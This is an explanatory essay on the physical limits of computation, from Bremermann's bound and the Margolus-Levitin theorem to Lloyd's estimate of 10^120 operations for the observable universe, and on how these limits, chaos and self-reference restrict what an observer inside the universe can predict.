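# Computational limits of the physical universe and what they make unpredictable from inside it

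## What it means for a physical limit to make something unpredictable

Physics appears to limit how fast a piece of matter can compute and how much information it can store. Since the 1960s, the biophysicist Hans Bremermann, the physicist Seth Lloyd and others have worked out such limits and used them to estimate the most computation the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Lloyd's estimate is about 10^120 elementary steps. Because this total is finite, it raises the question of whether the laws of physics determine some facts about the future or the past that nobody living under those laws could ever work out.

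The French astronomer and mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave this question its classic setting in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse all this. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to such an intelligence, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past. His model was astronomy, where Edmond Halley had predicted that a comet would return around the start of 1759, and Alexis Clairaut had then worked out, in what Laplace calls immense calculations, how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would shift the date. Laplace thought the human mind would always stay "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined, and he put the passage at the start of a book on how to reason with incomplete knowledge.

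Clairaut's calculation took labour, but Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate without using any physical resources. The physicist Rolf Landauer objected to this kind of calculation in 1967. Computers are physical objects, he argued, and a sensible theory of physics should not rely on calculations that nobody could carry out. *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, by the physicist Paul Davies, applies this argument to Laplace's intellect, which would have only the matter and time of the real universe to work with. Landauer also held that the limits on calculation shape the laws of physics themselves, and Davies infers that in very complex systems the laws for particles leave room for additional laws at a higher level. One can resist that inference, since Neptune presumably kept to its orbit before anyone knew it was there. The weaker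 claim, that finite resources limit what anyone can find out, holds whether or not Davies's inference is right.

Stating the weaker claim exactly requires a few terms. A bit is the unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Flipping is reversible because a second flip restores the starting value. Other steps are irreversible. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so someone who sees only the 0 cannot tell which pair went in. Erasing a bit is also irreversible, and the lost information passes into the surroundings as heat. Newton's equations of motion are reversible, which is why Laplace's intellect could read the past as easily as the future.

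An internal observer is any person or machine that is part of the universe and must use its matter, energy and time to predict it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish what such an embedded predictor can do from what an external one could do from outside the universe, with perfect knowledge of its state and laws. The external predictor only has to apply the laws, while the internal observer has to measure the starting state, store it and finish the calculation before the event happens.

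### Five ways for a prediction to fail

Household smoke detectors often contain a speck of radioactive americium, and no one can predict which of its atoms will decay next because decay involves quantum chance. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system changes according to an exact equation, so its state now fixes its state at every later time. Murthy and Usha Devi (2026) explain in *Causality, determinism and predictability* that chance enters at measurement, where the state gives only the probability of each outcome. Neither a faster computer nor a better description of the state would help predict the outcome. Physicists still disagree about the nature of this chance, and some interpretations of the theory attribute it to hidden deterministic motion.

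A prediction can also fail because data are missing. In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, the physicist Jean Bricmont gives the example of a clock in a locked drawer. Nobody can tell where its hands point, though its mechanism runs regularly.

Even with complete data and a known rule, there may be too much to compute. A courier with 81 addresses can visit them in about 6 × 10^120 different orders, which is more than the maximum number of operations Lloyd estimates the observable universe could have performed so far. It would therefore be impossible to find the shortest route by measuring every order.

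Finding a courier's shortest route does not require checking every route. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge families of routes at once. Such a method is a shortcut, meaning it reaches a result in far fewer steps than running the system or enumerating every possibility. A large number of possibilities does not by itself prove that no shortcut exists. The absence of any shortcut is called computational irreducibility, and Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most systems have this property. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) shows that the idea is hard to define. A definition cannot require every successful calculation to pass through the same states as the system, because a program could compute slightly different numbers at each step and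 correct the last one. It must also cover an infinite family of cases, because the fastest program for any single answer just prints it.

Some things are unpredictable because no general method exists for predicting them. When a phone app freezes, its owner may wonder whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can answer this question correctly for every program, however much time it has, so the general problem is undecidable. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, and Turing's proof concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory.

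Finally, the predictor may be part of what it predicts. A radio station warns of a jam on the ring road, drivers go another way, and the jam never forms. Rummens and Cuypers turn this into a paradox. A machine must write down in advance whether a voter will choose 0 or 1, and the voter reads the slip and always does the opposite. A correct prediction P must equal the vote A, but the voter makes A = not-P, so no value of P works, even with unlimited computing power. Yet the vote is fully determined. If the machine writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, the voter will choose 1, and anyone can work this out beforehand, and so can the machine. The paradox requires the voter to see the slip, since a secret forecast could be right. David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows more generally that even a clockwork universe could not contain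 an intellect that reliably predicts its future.

### Error growth and the price of a digit

Missing data matters most in chaotic systems, where small errors in the starting state grow exponentially:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(t/T)

Here T is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If a forecaster can tolerate errors up to size D, the forecast stays useful for a time T × ln(D/error(0)). Measuring the starting state to one more correct decimal digit makes error(0) ten times smaller, which lengthens the forecast by T × ln 10, or about 2.3 T. Each further digit adds the same 2.3 T but requires an instrument ten times more accurate than the last.

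Bricmont's simplest illustration is a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: multiply by ten and drop the digit before the decimal point. So 0.3719 becomes 0.719, then 0.19. Each step removes the first decimal digit. Someone who knows the starting number to twenty digits knows only one digit of the result after nineteen steps and none after twenty, even though the rule is deterministic.

The planets behave similarly, but more slowly. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) puts the Lyapunov time of the inner solar system at about 5 million years and uses the working rule that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Knowing the Earth's position to the width of an atom would extend the forecast to only about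 210 million years, while the solar system is 4.6 billion years old.

Beyond 100 million years, Laskar treats any calculated path as one possibility among many and asks what the possibilities include. In 1994 he extended a simulated orbit in stretches of 500 million years. At each stage he compared paths that differed by 15 metres and kept the one that made Mercury's orbit most elongated. After 13 rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, Mercury was on a path where it could hit Venus. The same procedure produced no collision when he applied it to Venus, Earth and Mars. Calculations can therefore still show a good deal about the range of possible paths when they can't predict the individual path.

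Forecasts of chaotic systems tend to become data-limited, meaning that nobody can know the starting state to enough digits, long before they exceed a computer's capacity. The accuracy required of the measurement grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. The memory required grows only in proportion to that length, because each extra decimal digit takes about 3.3 more bits per stored number.

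The digit rule fails in turbulent air. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) sets out an argument by the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. An error in the smallest eddies spreads to eddies twice as large, then to the next size up, and each transfer takes about one turnover of eddies of that size. Each halving in size multiplies the turnover time by about 0.63, so even an endless series of transfers takes only about 2.7 turnovers of the largest eddies. Making the starting error smaller therefore hardly lengthens the forecast. The exponential rule holds again for errors smaller than the slowest, finest motions of the air, but each extra digit then adds very little time. For a wind of 10 metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, the paper's formulas give a Lyapunov time of about three thousandths of a second, so 100 more seconds of forecast would take over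 13,000 extra digits. The random heat motion of the molecules would swamp the measurement long before it reached that precision.

It is less certain how far ahead this limit lies for weather. The traditional figure of about two weeks comes from a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged it with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For dates throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting data until the model's forecast matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and in a subset of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they needed to know the outcome to find those starting data. When they fed the same data to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21 per cent at best, which suggests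 that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

AI weather models owe part of their accuracy to a shortcut that makes errors grow more slowly in them than in the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on a simplified mathematical model of weather with slow, large motions and fast, small ones. Networks that saw only the slow motions, at coarse time intervals, forecast those motions about seven times more accurately than networks that saw everything, because they learned the average effect of the small motions without their rapid error growth. A forecast that lasts 33 days inside an AI weather model is therefore weak evidence about how long the atmosphere itself stays predictable.

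Hassanzadeh and colleagues also simulated the weather backwards in time. The ordinary equations fail quickly in that direction because reversed friction amplifies small errors instead of damping them. A network trained on coarse data made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future, whereas Laplace's intellect would have found both directions equally easy.

### Determined but out of reach

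Determinism, as the philosopher Carl Hoefer defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, holds if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes the way they go afterwards. Predictability concerns what some observer can measure and compute. Karl Popper conflated the two when he defined determinism as the doctrine that the future state of any closed system can be predicted, and *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) treats this confusion as a common one. The clock in the drawer and the contrary voter are determined, yet some observers cannot predict them. If the atoms in a gram of radium decay by pure chance, the next decay is neither determined nor predictable, yet anyone can predict that half the radium will be gone in 1,600 years. Failed predictions cannot show that the future is open, because an erratic system may be following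 a rule that nobody has found.

If a finite universe can hold only so many bits, it has only finitely many distinguishable states. If it is also deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. An outside observer with enough memory and time could follow the whole cycle and answer any question about it, so nothing in such a universe is undecidable in Turing's sense. Davies accepts that the number of states is finite and expects the universe to revisit them over an extremely long time. But the same finiteness limits an observer inside the universe, whose available memory and operations run out long before the cycle is complete.

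The starting data may also be finite. Hoefer points out that determinism usually assumes a perfectly precise state of the world. If a region can hold only finitely many bits, it is unclear whether a position has a hundredth decimal digit. In Bricmont's rule, if a number's digits after the fiftieth had no definite values, the fifty-first step would have no definite digits to act on. The distinction between unpredictable and undetermined then becomes less clear, because the missing digits would not exist in nature, not just be unknown to us.

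The question is whether any observer inside the universe could correctly work out a given feature of a system's past or future with the matter, energy and time the universe supplies, and, if the feature lies in the future, do so before it happens. A limit on computing doesn't affect quantum chance or the contrary voter, who defeats predictors of every size. It does limit how many digits anyone can store, though measurement usually fails first. Its direct effect is to limit how much work a computation can involve. Some answers may be computable in principle but need more operations or memory than the universe has, by every known or assumed method. A better method could change that conclusion. Someone who knew only how to try every order would wrongly conclude that the courier's problem with 81 addresses was impossible to solve within those limits.

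## One kilogram of matter as a computer

An observer inside the universe has to compute with matter, so the speed at which matter can process information limits what the observer can predict. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including its power supply. He counted a bit as processed when it was sent along a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

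A machine has to represent information physically, and Bremermann supposed that it uses energy to do so. A machine of mass m contains at most an energy of mc^2, where c is the speed of light. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time t cannot determine an energy more finely than h/t, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule seconds. The machine then does best to divide its energy into portions of size h/t. Each portion is either present or absent, so it carries one bit. There are mc^2 t/h portions, which gives a limit of

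mc^2/h bits per second

For one kilogram this is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. His figure per gram is the same number rounded up.

Bremermann then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had run for as long as the Earth has existed, and estimated that it could have processed no more than about 10^93 bits. But his inputs multiply to only 4 × 10^91 bits if the Earth is one billion years old and 4 × 10^92 if it is ten billion, the two ages he used. With the modern age of 4.5 billion years and the unrounded limit, the total is 1.2 × 10^92.

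He compared his total with the number of possible move sequences in chess, about 10^120, and concluded that faster machines alone would not solve problems of this kind. In a smaller example, he wrongly thought it was impossible to search every combination of 300 yes-or-no variables, about 2 × 10^90 of them, even at one bit per combination. The Earth-sized computer would finish that search in about 80 million years. It would fail only if it had to read all 300 values in each combination, which would take 24 billion years.

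The weak point in the derivation is its use of the uncertainty principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm argued in 1961 that the principle does not limit how precisely one can measure energy in a given time. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bekenstein and Schiffer, 1990) lists further objections. Bremermann's later versions relied on a formula for classical communication channels to reach a quantum result, and his treatment of noise was unclear.

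Bekenstein and Schiffer nevertheless recovered his number by counting states. If a signal lasting a time t is approximated as repeating, it can contain only quanta (packets of energy, such as photons) whose energies are whole multiples of h/t. A signal with energy at most E has at most k = Et/h of these units to distribute among its quanta. There are at most 2^k ways to do this, even counting different orders separately, so the signal carries at most k bits, or E/h bits per second.

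This is Bremermann's limit for a single channel. He believed it held for any number of channels, but Bekenstein and Schiffer found that when many orderly channels share the energy, the limit rises with the logarithm of their number. Their result also concerns sending bits, whereas a computer has to change them.

### How fast a quantum state can change

When a bit flips, the system that holds it moves to an orthogonal state, one that a measurement can distinguish from the original with certainty. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time h/(4E) to make this change.

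Their proof uses only a little trigonometry. Let E_0, E_1, E_2, ... be the energies an isolated system can have, measured relative to the lowest, so that E_0 = 0. A quantum state is usually a superposition of states with different energies. Let p_n be the probability that a measurement would find the energy E_n. These probabilities add up to 1, and the average energy E is the sum of p_n E_n over all n.

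The probabilities stay constant over time, but each energy component also has a phase, an angle that turns at the rate E_n/ħ, where ħ is h divided by 2π. A complex number S measures how much the state at time t still overlaps with the starting state:

real part of S = sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ)

imaginary part of S = −sum of p_n sin(E_n t/ħ)

At the start every angle is zero, so S = 1. The state is perfectly distinguishable from the starting state when S = 0, which requires the real and imaginary parts of S to both be zero.

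The proof uses an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

The two sides are equal at x = 0 and x = π, and the left side is larger everywhere else. Now set x = E_n t/ħ, multiply both sides by p_n and add up over all the energies. The left side becomes the real part of S. On the right, the ones add up to 1, the x terms add up to Et/ħ, and the sines add up to minus the imaginary part of S:

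real part of S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) × (imaginary part of S)

When S = 0, both parts vanish and the line becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ). Rearranging gives

t ≥ πħ/(2E) = h/(4E)

The two sides of the inequality are equal only when x is 0 or π, so a system reaches this limit only if x takes one of those values for every energy it contains. The system must therefore be equally likely to have energy 0 or 2E. It then alternates between two distinguishable states, and each switch takes h/4E.

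A computer usually has to pass through many states instead of alternating between two. Margolus and Levitin showed that in a closed cycle of N mutually distinguishable states, each step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E. With N = 2 this is h/4E again, and for a long cycle it approaches h/2E. They used the long-cycle rate to calculate that one extra joule can speed up a computer by at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

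An older bound uses the spread of the energy, its standard deviation ΔE, instead of the average. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm published it in 1945, and Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, set out the derivation. Let P be the probability that a measurement would still find the system in its starting state. The general uncertainty relation of quantum mechanics limits how fast P can change:

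rate of change of P ≤ (2ΔE/ħ) × √(P(1 − P))

P starts at 1 and has to reach 0. Integrating between these values gives t ≥ πħ/(2ΔE), or h/(4ΔE). The time-energy uncertainty principle therefore limits how fast a system can change, whereas Bremermann read it as a limit on measurement.

The older bound is weak when a system has a small chance of a very high energy. Take a system with one chance in 10,000 of having 10,000 units of energy, and otherwise none. Its average energy is 1 unit but its spread is about 100, so the older bound allows it to change about 100 times faster than the newer one does. In fact it never reaches a distinguishable state, because 99.99 per cent of its state stays fixed. The older bound is stronger when a system's energy is high but nearly definite. A system with an exactly definite energy has zero spread and never changes, however large that energy is. Both bounds hold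 for every isolated system, so the longer of the two minimum times applies.

### A laptop at the limits of physics

In 2000 Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used the newer bound to work out the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do. He called it the ultimate laptop. He assumed that all of its rest energy, mc^2 = 8.99 × 10^16 joules, goes into logical operations and that each operation takes at least h/4E. This gives

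operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ) = 5.4258 × 10^50

which is four times Bremermann's number of bits.

Dividing the work among many parallel processors does not raise the total number of operations per second. If N logic gates (the components that each carry out one operation) share the energy equally, each runs N times more slowly than a single gate with all the energy, so the total stays the same. Concentrating the energy in fewer gates makes each one faster, which suits problems whose steps must be done in sequence.

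Even this speed only slightly increases the size of problem that exhaustive search can solve. If the ultimate laptop needed only one operation to check each order in which a courier can visit a list of addresses, it would take about four months to check every order for 46 addresses, 15 years for 47, and over 700 years for 48.

Lloyd calculated the memory from entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. A system with W possible states can store log2 W bits, and its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so its memory is S/(k ln 2) bits. To estimate the largest possible entropy, he treated the kilogram as if it had turned entirely into light. Light with that much energy E in a litre has a temperature T of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin and an entropy of 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits.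 Other kinds of particle would add a little, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold.

If the ultimate laptop uses all this memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop's ten centimetres. Each bit flips more than eight billion times in that interval, so distant parts must work almost independently. Lloyd remarks that the laptop's memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and the calculation assumes complete control over that memory.

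Real computers are much slower because nearly all their energy stays locked in the mass of their atoms and because they use many electrons to store each bit. Lloyd also estimated what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do without turning into radiation. It has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10^15 times a second, a rate that the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. But reading out even 10^23 of those bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits a second, would take more than 3,000 years.

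### Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole

If the kilogram shrinks while its energy stays the same, its speed limit does not change, but its memory falls and signals take less time to cross it. It can shrink until it becomes a black hole, where not even light can escape from inside a surface called the horizon. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.485 × 10^-27 metres. Its entropy, divided by k, is a quarter of the horizon's area measured in squares of the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. From this Lloyd calculated a memory of 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about 4,800 terabytes, or the capacity of a couple of hundred large hard drives.

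At the limiting speed, an average bit of the black hole would flip in about 7 × 10^-35 seconds. Light would need about a fifth of that time to travel halfway around the horizon. Every bit could therefore influence every other between one flip and the next, and the machine would work through its steps almost entirely in sequence. Lloyd's three versions of the kilogram compare as follows:

| Form of the kilogram | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
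|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 |
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

The black hole exactly reaches a more general limit on memory, the Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

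2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits

A rough argument shows why the limit depends on energy times size. A quantum that fits inside a region of radius R needs an energy of at least about ħc/R, because a shorter wavelength means a higher energy. So an energy E can supply at most about ER/(ħc) quanta, and the number of bits can't be much larger than that.

Bekenstein originally based the bound on the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never decreases. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world, and the horizon grows by at least an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object could hold more entropy than the bound allows, the horizon's growth might not make up for the loss, and total entropy would fall.

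For one kilogram in a volume of one litre, the Bekenstein bound is about 10^42 bits, far above the 2 × 10^31 bits that Lloyd found for radiation. For a one-kilogram black hole, the bound is 3.8 × 10^16 bits, the same as the value calculated from the area of its horizon.

Bekenstein and Schiffer report that direct counts of the states of quantum fields in boxes of various shapes have always agreed with the bound. Some calculations that use an average energy at very low temperature violate it. Bekenstein and Schiffer discount these results because the energy in such a box fluctuates so much that its average is a poor estimate of the actual energy. Bekenstein's *Limitations on Quantum Information from Black Hole Physics* (2001) derives the bound for systems with a definite boundary whose own gravity is weak.

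Nobody knows whether a black hole could serve as a computer. It loses energy as radiation, and Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, enough for at most 10^32 operations. A user would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole and recover the answer from the radiation, which is possible only if the radiation carries the information out.

Errors are a further difficulty. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) compares the number of operations a black hole can perform in its lifetime with its memory capacity. For a one-kilogram black hole, the paper's formulas imply that an error rate above roughly one in 2 × 10^15 operations would produce more error data than the hole could store. Reilly and Lloyd judge the problem physically intractable.

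### The heat of forgetting

The speed limit depends on how much energy a computer contains, and a computer can in principle reuse that energy. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how much turns into heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must give off heat when it loses information.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into one, so a trace of the old value must survive somewhere, for example in the motion of nearby molecules. This doubles the number of states those molecules could be in and raises their entropy by k ln 2. At a temperature T, the increase in entropy corresponds to heat of at least

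kT ln 2 per erased bit

At room temperature, erasing one bit of information dissipates at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor loses about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times as much.

John von Neumann speculated around 1950 that every logical operation must dissipate at least this much energy. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so. Flipping a bit loses no information, but AND, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does.

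Keeping the inputs avoids the loss. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores all three bits to their starting values.

Keeping every input soon fills the memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without irreversibly erasing information. The computer finds the answer reversibly, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. Any computation can therefore run with no minimum amount of heat released per operation. In Lloyd's description, the computer takes energy from a store such as a battery, uses it to operate a gate, and returns it afterwards.

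Seth Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram laptop could not run at full speed without reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. If each of its 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the heat would use up all the energy in its mass in about 6 × 10^-14 seconds.

A computer that corrects errors still has to erase the record of what went wrong. Lloyd assumed that the laptop radiates this information away from its surface at the temperature of its memory. It could then remove errors fast enough only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts of power, about the output of the Sun. He took this as a sign that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the number of blank bits needed for corrections also keeps growing with the length of the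 computation, however low the error rate.

### Computing without distinguishable steps

The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a new, perfectly distinguishable state, so it limits computers only if each operation requires reaching one. In Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), Levitin called the limit "an absolute law of nature, just like the speed of light". He and Tommaso Toffoli had just proved that the bound combining average energy and energy spread is the best possible for isolated systems. He expected computers to reach the limit in 75 to 80 years if they kept improving at their historical pace.

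Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, disproved the assumption that each operation requires a new distinguishable state. He constructed Hamiltonians, which determine a quantum system's energies and how it changes, that let a machine perform any number of operations while passing through only a few distinguishable states.

Suppose a computation applies G gates in order to some qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Jordan adds a clock, a row of extra qubits of which exactly one is 1. The position of the 1 records how many gates have acted. His Hamiltonian, which builds on a design by Richard Feynman, can move the 1 forward one place while applying the next gate, or back one place while undoing the last one. The position then behaves like a particle moving freely along a line.

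Jordan starts the particle as a forward-moving wave spread over about G places. Such a wave would seem to have carried out part of the computation before it starts, so he begins the list with about G gates that do nothing, which lets the whole wave start before the first real gate. He adds about as many at the end so that the wave can end up entirely beyond the last real gate.

When a wave G places wide moves forward one place, it overlaps almost completely with its earlier position. It has to move about G places to become perfectly distinguishable from its starting state. The system therefore passes through about three mutually distinguishable states while it performs G gates, however large G is. The theorem still holds because it limits the number of distinguishable states, not the number of gates.

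Waves of this kind spread out as they travel, so the computation might be unfinished at the last measurement. In one worked example, Jordan uses 2G gates of padding at each end, and all the gates are complete at the measurement at least 88 per cent of the time. The gates act in the right order despite their uncertain timing because the timings are all correlated, so if the first gate acts early, the second does too.

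The gain depends on what one holds fixed. If the interactions between qubits have a constant strength, the average energy falls as 1/G^2 while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G, so the number of gates per second per joule grows without limit as G increases. To make the speed itself grow at a fixed energy, one has to multiply the Hamiltonian by G^2, which makes every interaction G^2 times stronger. Jordan left open whether the speed could grow without limit if both the energy and the interaction strength stayed bounded.

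Lloyd's figure is hard to beat this way because of the interaction strengths required. Jordan gives a second design, in which the wave keeps its shape. It performs roughly J/ħ gates per second, where J is the strength of each interaction. Interactions of about one electronvolt, typical of chemical bonds, would give about 10^15 gates per second. For a single clock to reach Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 per second, J would have to be about 6 × 10^16 joules, nearly two thirds of the kilogram's rest energy. Many clocks could run side by side, but each would need its own qubits and interactions, so the total would depend on how many fit into the available space and mass.

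Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed, and he expects the limit to come from additional physical facts. If signals travel no faster than v and at most ρ qubits fit into a unit of volume, a gate that acts on two neighbouring qubits takes at least about

1/(ρ^(1/3) × v) seconds

A signal moving at the speed of light takes about 3 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between qubits one atom's width apart. A gate that acts on two randomly chosen qubits in a machine with n of them takes about n^(1/3) times as long. W. W. Bledsoe made a related calculation in 1960, after Bremermann told him of his conjecture. He used Bremermann's rate, the speed of light and the density of the heaviest ordinary materials to calculate that no computer could retrieve a bit from its memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds.

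A limit that does not depend on the material would have to use the largest information density that gravity allows. Jordan is cautious about this step because it may not be clear what it means for two qubits to be neighbours where quantum effects of gravity are strong.

Reilly and Lloyd restate the original limit, that a system with energy E can perform at most 2Et/(πħ) operations in time t, and present it as a consequence of the Margolus-Levitin theorem. They add that quantum computers reach the limit if E is the energy of the interactions that apply the gates. They do not discuss Jordan's designs. Jordan instead counts energy as the average energy of the whole system above its lowest state, which in his designs can be tiny even when the interactions are strong.

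The minimum time h/4E is a theorem, but the limit on operations is an interpretation of it, and Jordan's counterexamples show that this interpretation is wrong in general. The limit may still be roughly right for machines whose interactions are no stronger than their energy allows, though none of the works discussed here proves this.

Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 also assumes that E is the kilogram's entire rest energy. In the theorem, E is only the energy above the lowest state the system can reach, and a cold lump of iron is already close to that state unless its protons and neutrons can turn into radiation. Lloyd points out that matter could do this by forming a black hole that then evaporates. His estimate for the observable universe multiplies energy by time in the same way, so it depends on the same assumption.

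## The observable universe as a computer

Light has had 13.8 billion years to travel since the Big Bang, so no signal from beyond a certain distance can yet have reached Earth. Cosmologists call this boundary the particle horizon and the region inside it the observable universe. Space may extend far beyond it, but no result computed there can have reached Earth. Davies therefore uses "universe" to mean one causal region, the part of space whose information could in principle reach a given place, and leaves open whether space as a whole is finite. Estimates of how much the universe can compute concern such a region. Observers in a distant galaxy have their own region, with about the same capacity.

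### Energy multiplied by age

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the speed limit he had used for the one-kilogram laptop to the observable universe. Under that limit, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. He ignored factors such as 2 and π, so he expected his results to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

Let t be the age of the universe and ρ the average density of its matter. Light covers a distance ct in that time, so Lloyd took the volume inside the horizon to be about c^3 t^3. Each unit of volume contains an energy ρc^2, which gives

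energy ≈ ρc^2 × c^3 t^3 = ρc^5 t^3

Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives the total:

operations ≈ ρc^5 t^4/ħ

Today's rate can represent the rate throughout history because matter keeps its energy as space expands. A region that expands with space always contains the same atoms, with the same mass, so it can perform the same number of operations per second.

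Lloyd treated the first 700,000 years separately because most of the energy was then radiation. Expansion stretches the wavelength of light, which reduces the energy of each photon. During this period, the energy in an expanding region fell as 1/√t, where t is the time since the Big Bang. The maximum speed of computation is proportional to energy, so it rises without limit towards the Big Bang. Adding up this rate from time zero still gives a finite total, at most twice the number of operations the region could have performed with its final energy throughout. Inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion that many cosmologists place before this period, adds a negligible 10^20 operations, give or take a factor of 10^12.

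The formula becomes simpler if the universe has its critical density, at which matter is moving apart just fast enough to escape its own gravity. A galaxy at distance R recedes at a speed HR, where H is the expansion rate, roughly 1/t. Setting the galaxy's energy of motion equal to its gravitational energy gives

H^2 R^2/2 = 4πGρR^2/3, so ρ = 3H^2/(8πG) ≈ 1/(Gt^2)

Putting this density into the formula for operations gives

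operations ≈ t^2 c^5/(ħG) = (t/t_P)^2

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. The universe could therefore have performed about as many operations as the square of its age in Planck times. The total grows as the square of the age because the horizon moves outwards, so more and more matter comes within it.

Gravity might also contribute operations. Lloyd argued that gravitational energy is equal in size to the energy of matter, which would double the total number of operations, but he treated this as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

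### Why the estimates differ a thousandfold

Lloyd rounded the results of both formulas to 10^120 operations, but the results differ. With his density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and age of 10 billion years, the formula that uses the density gives 2 × 10^119 operations and the one that uses the Planck time gives 3 × 10^121.

Better measurements narrow the gap but don't close it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) uses a matter density of 2.69 × 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre. With that value and an age of 13.8 billion years, the formulas give 2 × 10^120 and 7 × 10^121. Replacing 3H^2/(8π) with 1/t^2 accounts for about a factor of nine in the remaining gap. The other factor of three arises because matter makes up less than a third of the critical density.

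Most of the rest is dark energy, the unexplained component that makes the universe's expansion speed up. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, gives the standard shares as 4.9 per cent ordinary matter, 26.8 per cent dark matter, which is known only through its gravity, and 68.3 per cent dark energy. Whether to count dark energy depends on its nature. If it is the constant energy of empty space, it is part of the lowest energy the universe can have, and the speed limit counts only energy above that. *A Heuristic Study of Temperature* (2025) adds up energy over the universe's history and gets 10^122 operations with dark energy, or between 10^120 and 10^121 without it.

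The size of the region matters even more. Space expanded while the light was traveling, so the particle horizon now lies about 46 billion light years from Earth, and the volume inside it is 160 times c^3 t^3. That volume contains about 10^54 kilograms of matter. If all of it had computed at the limiting speed for 13.8 billion years, it would have performed 2 × 10^122 operations.

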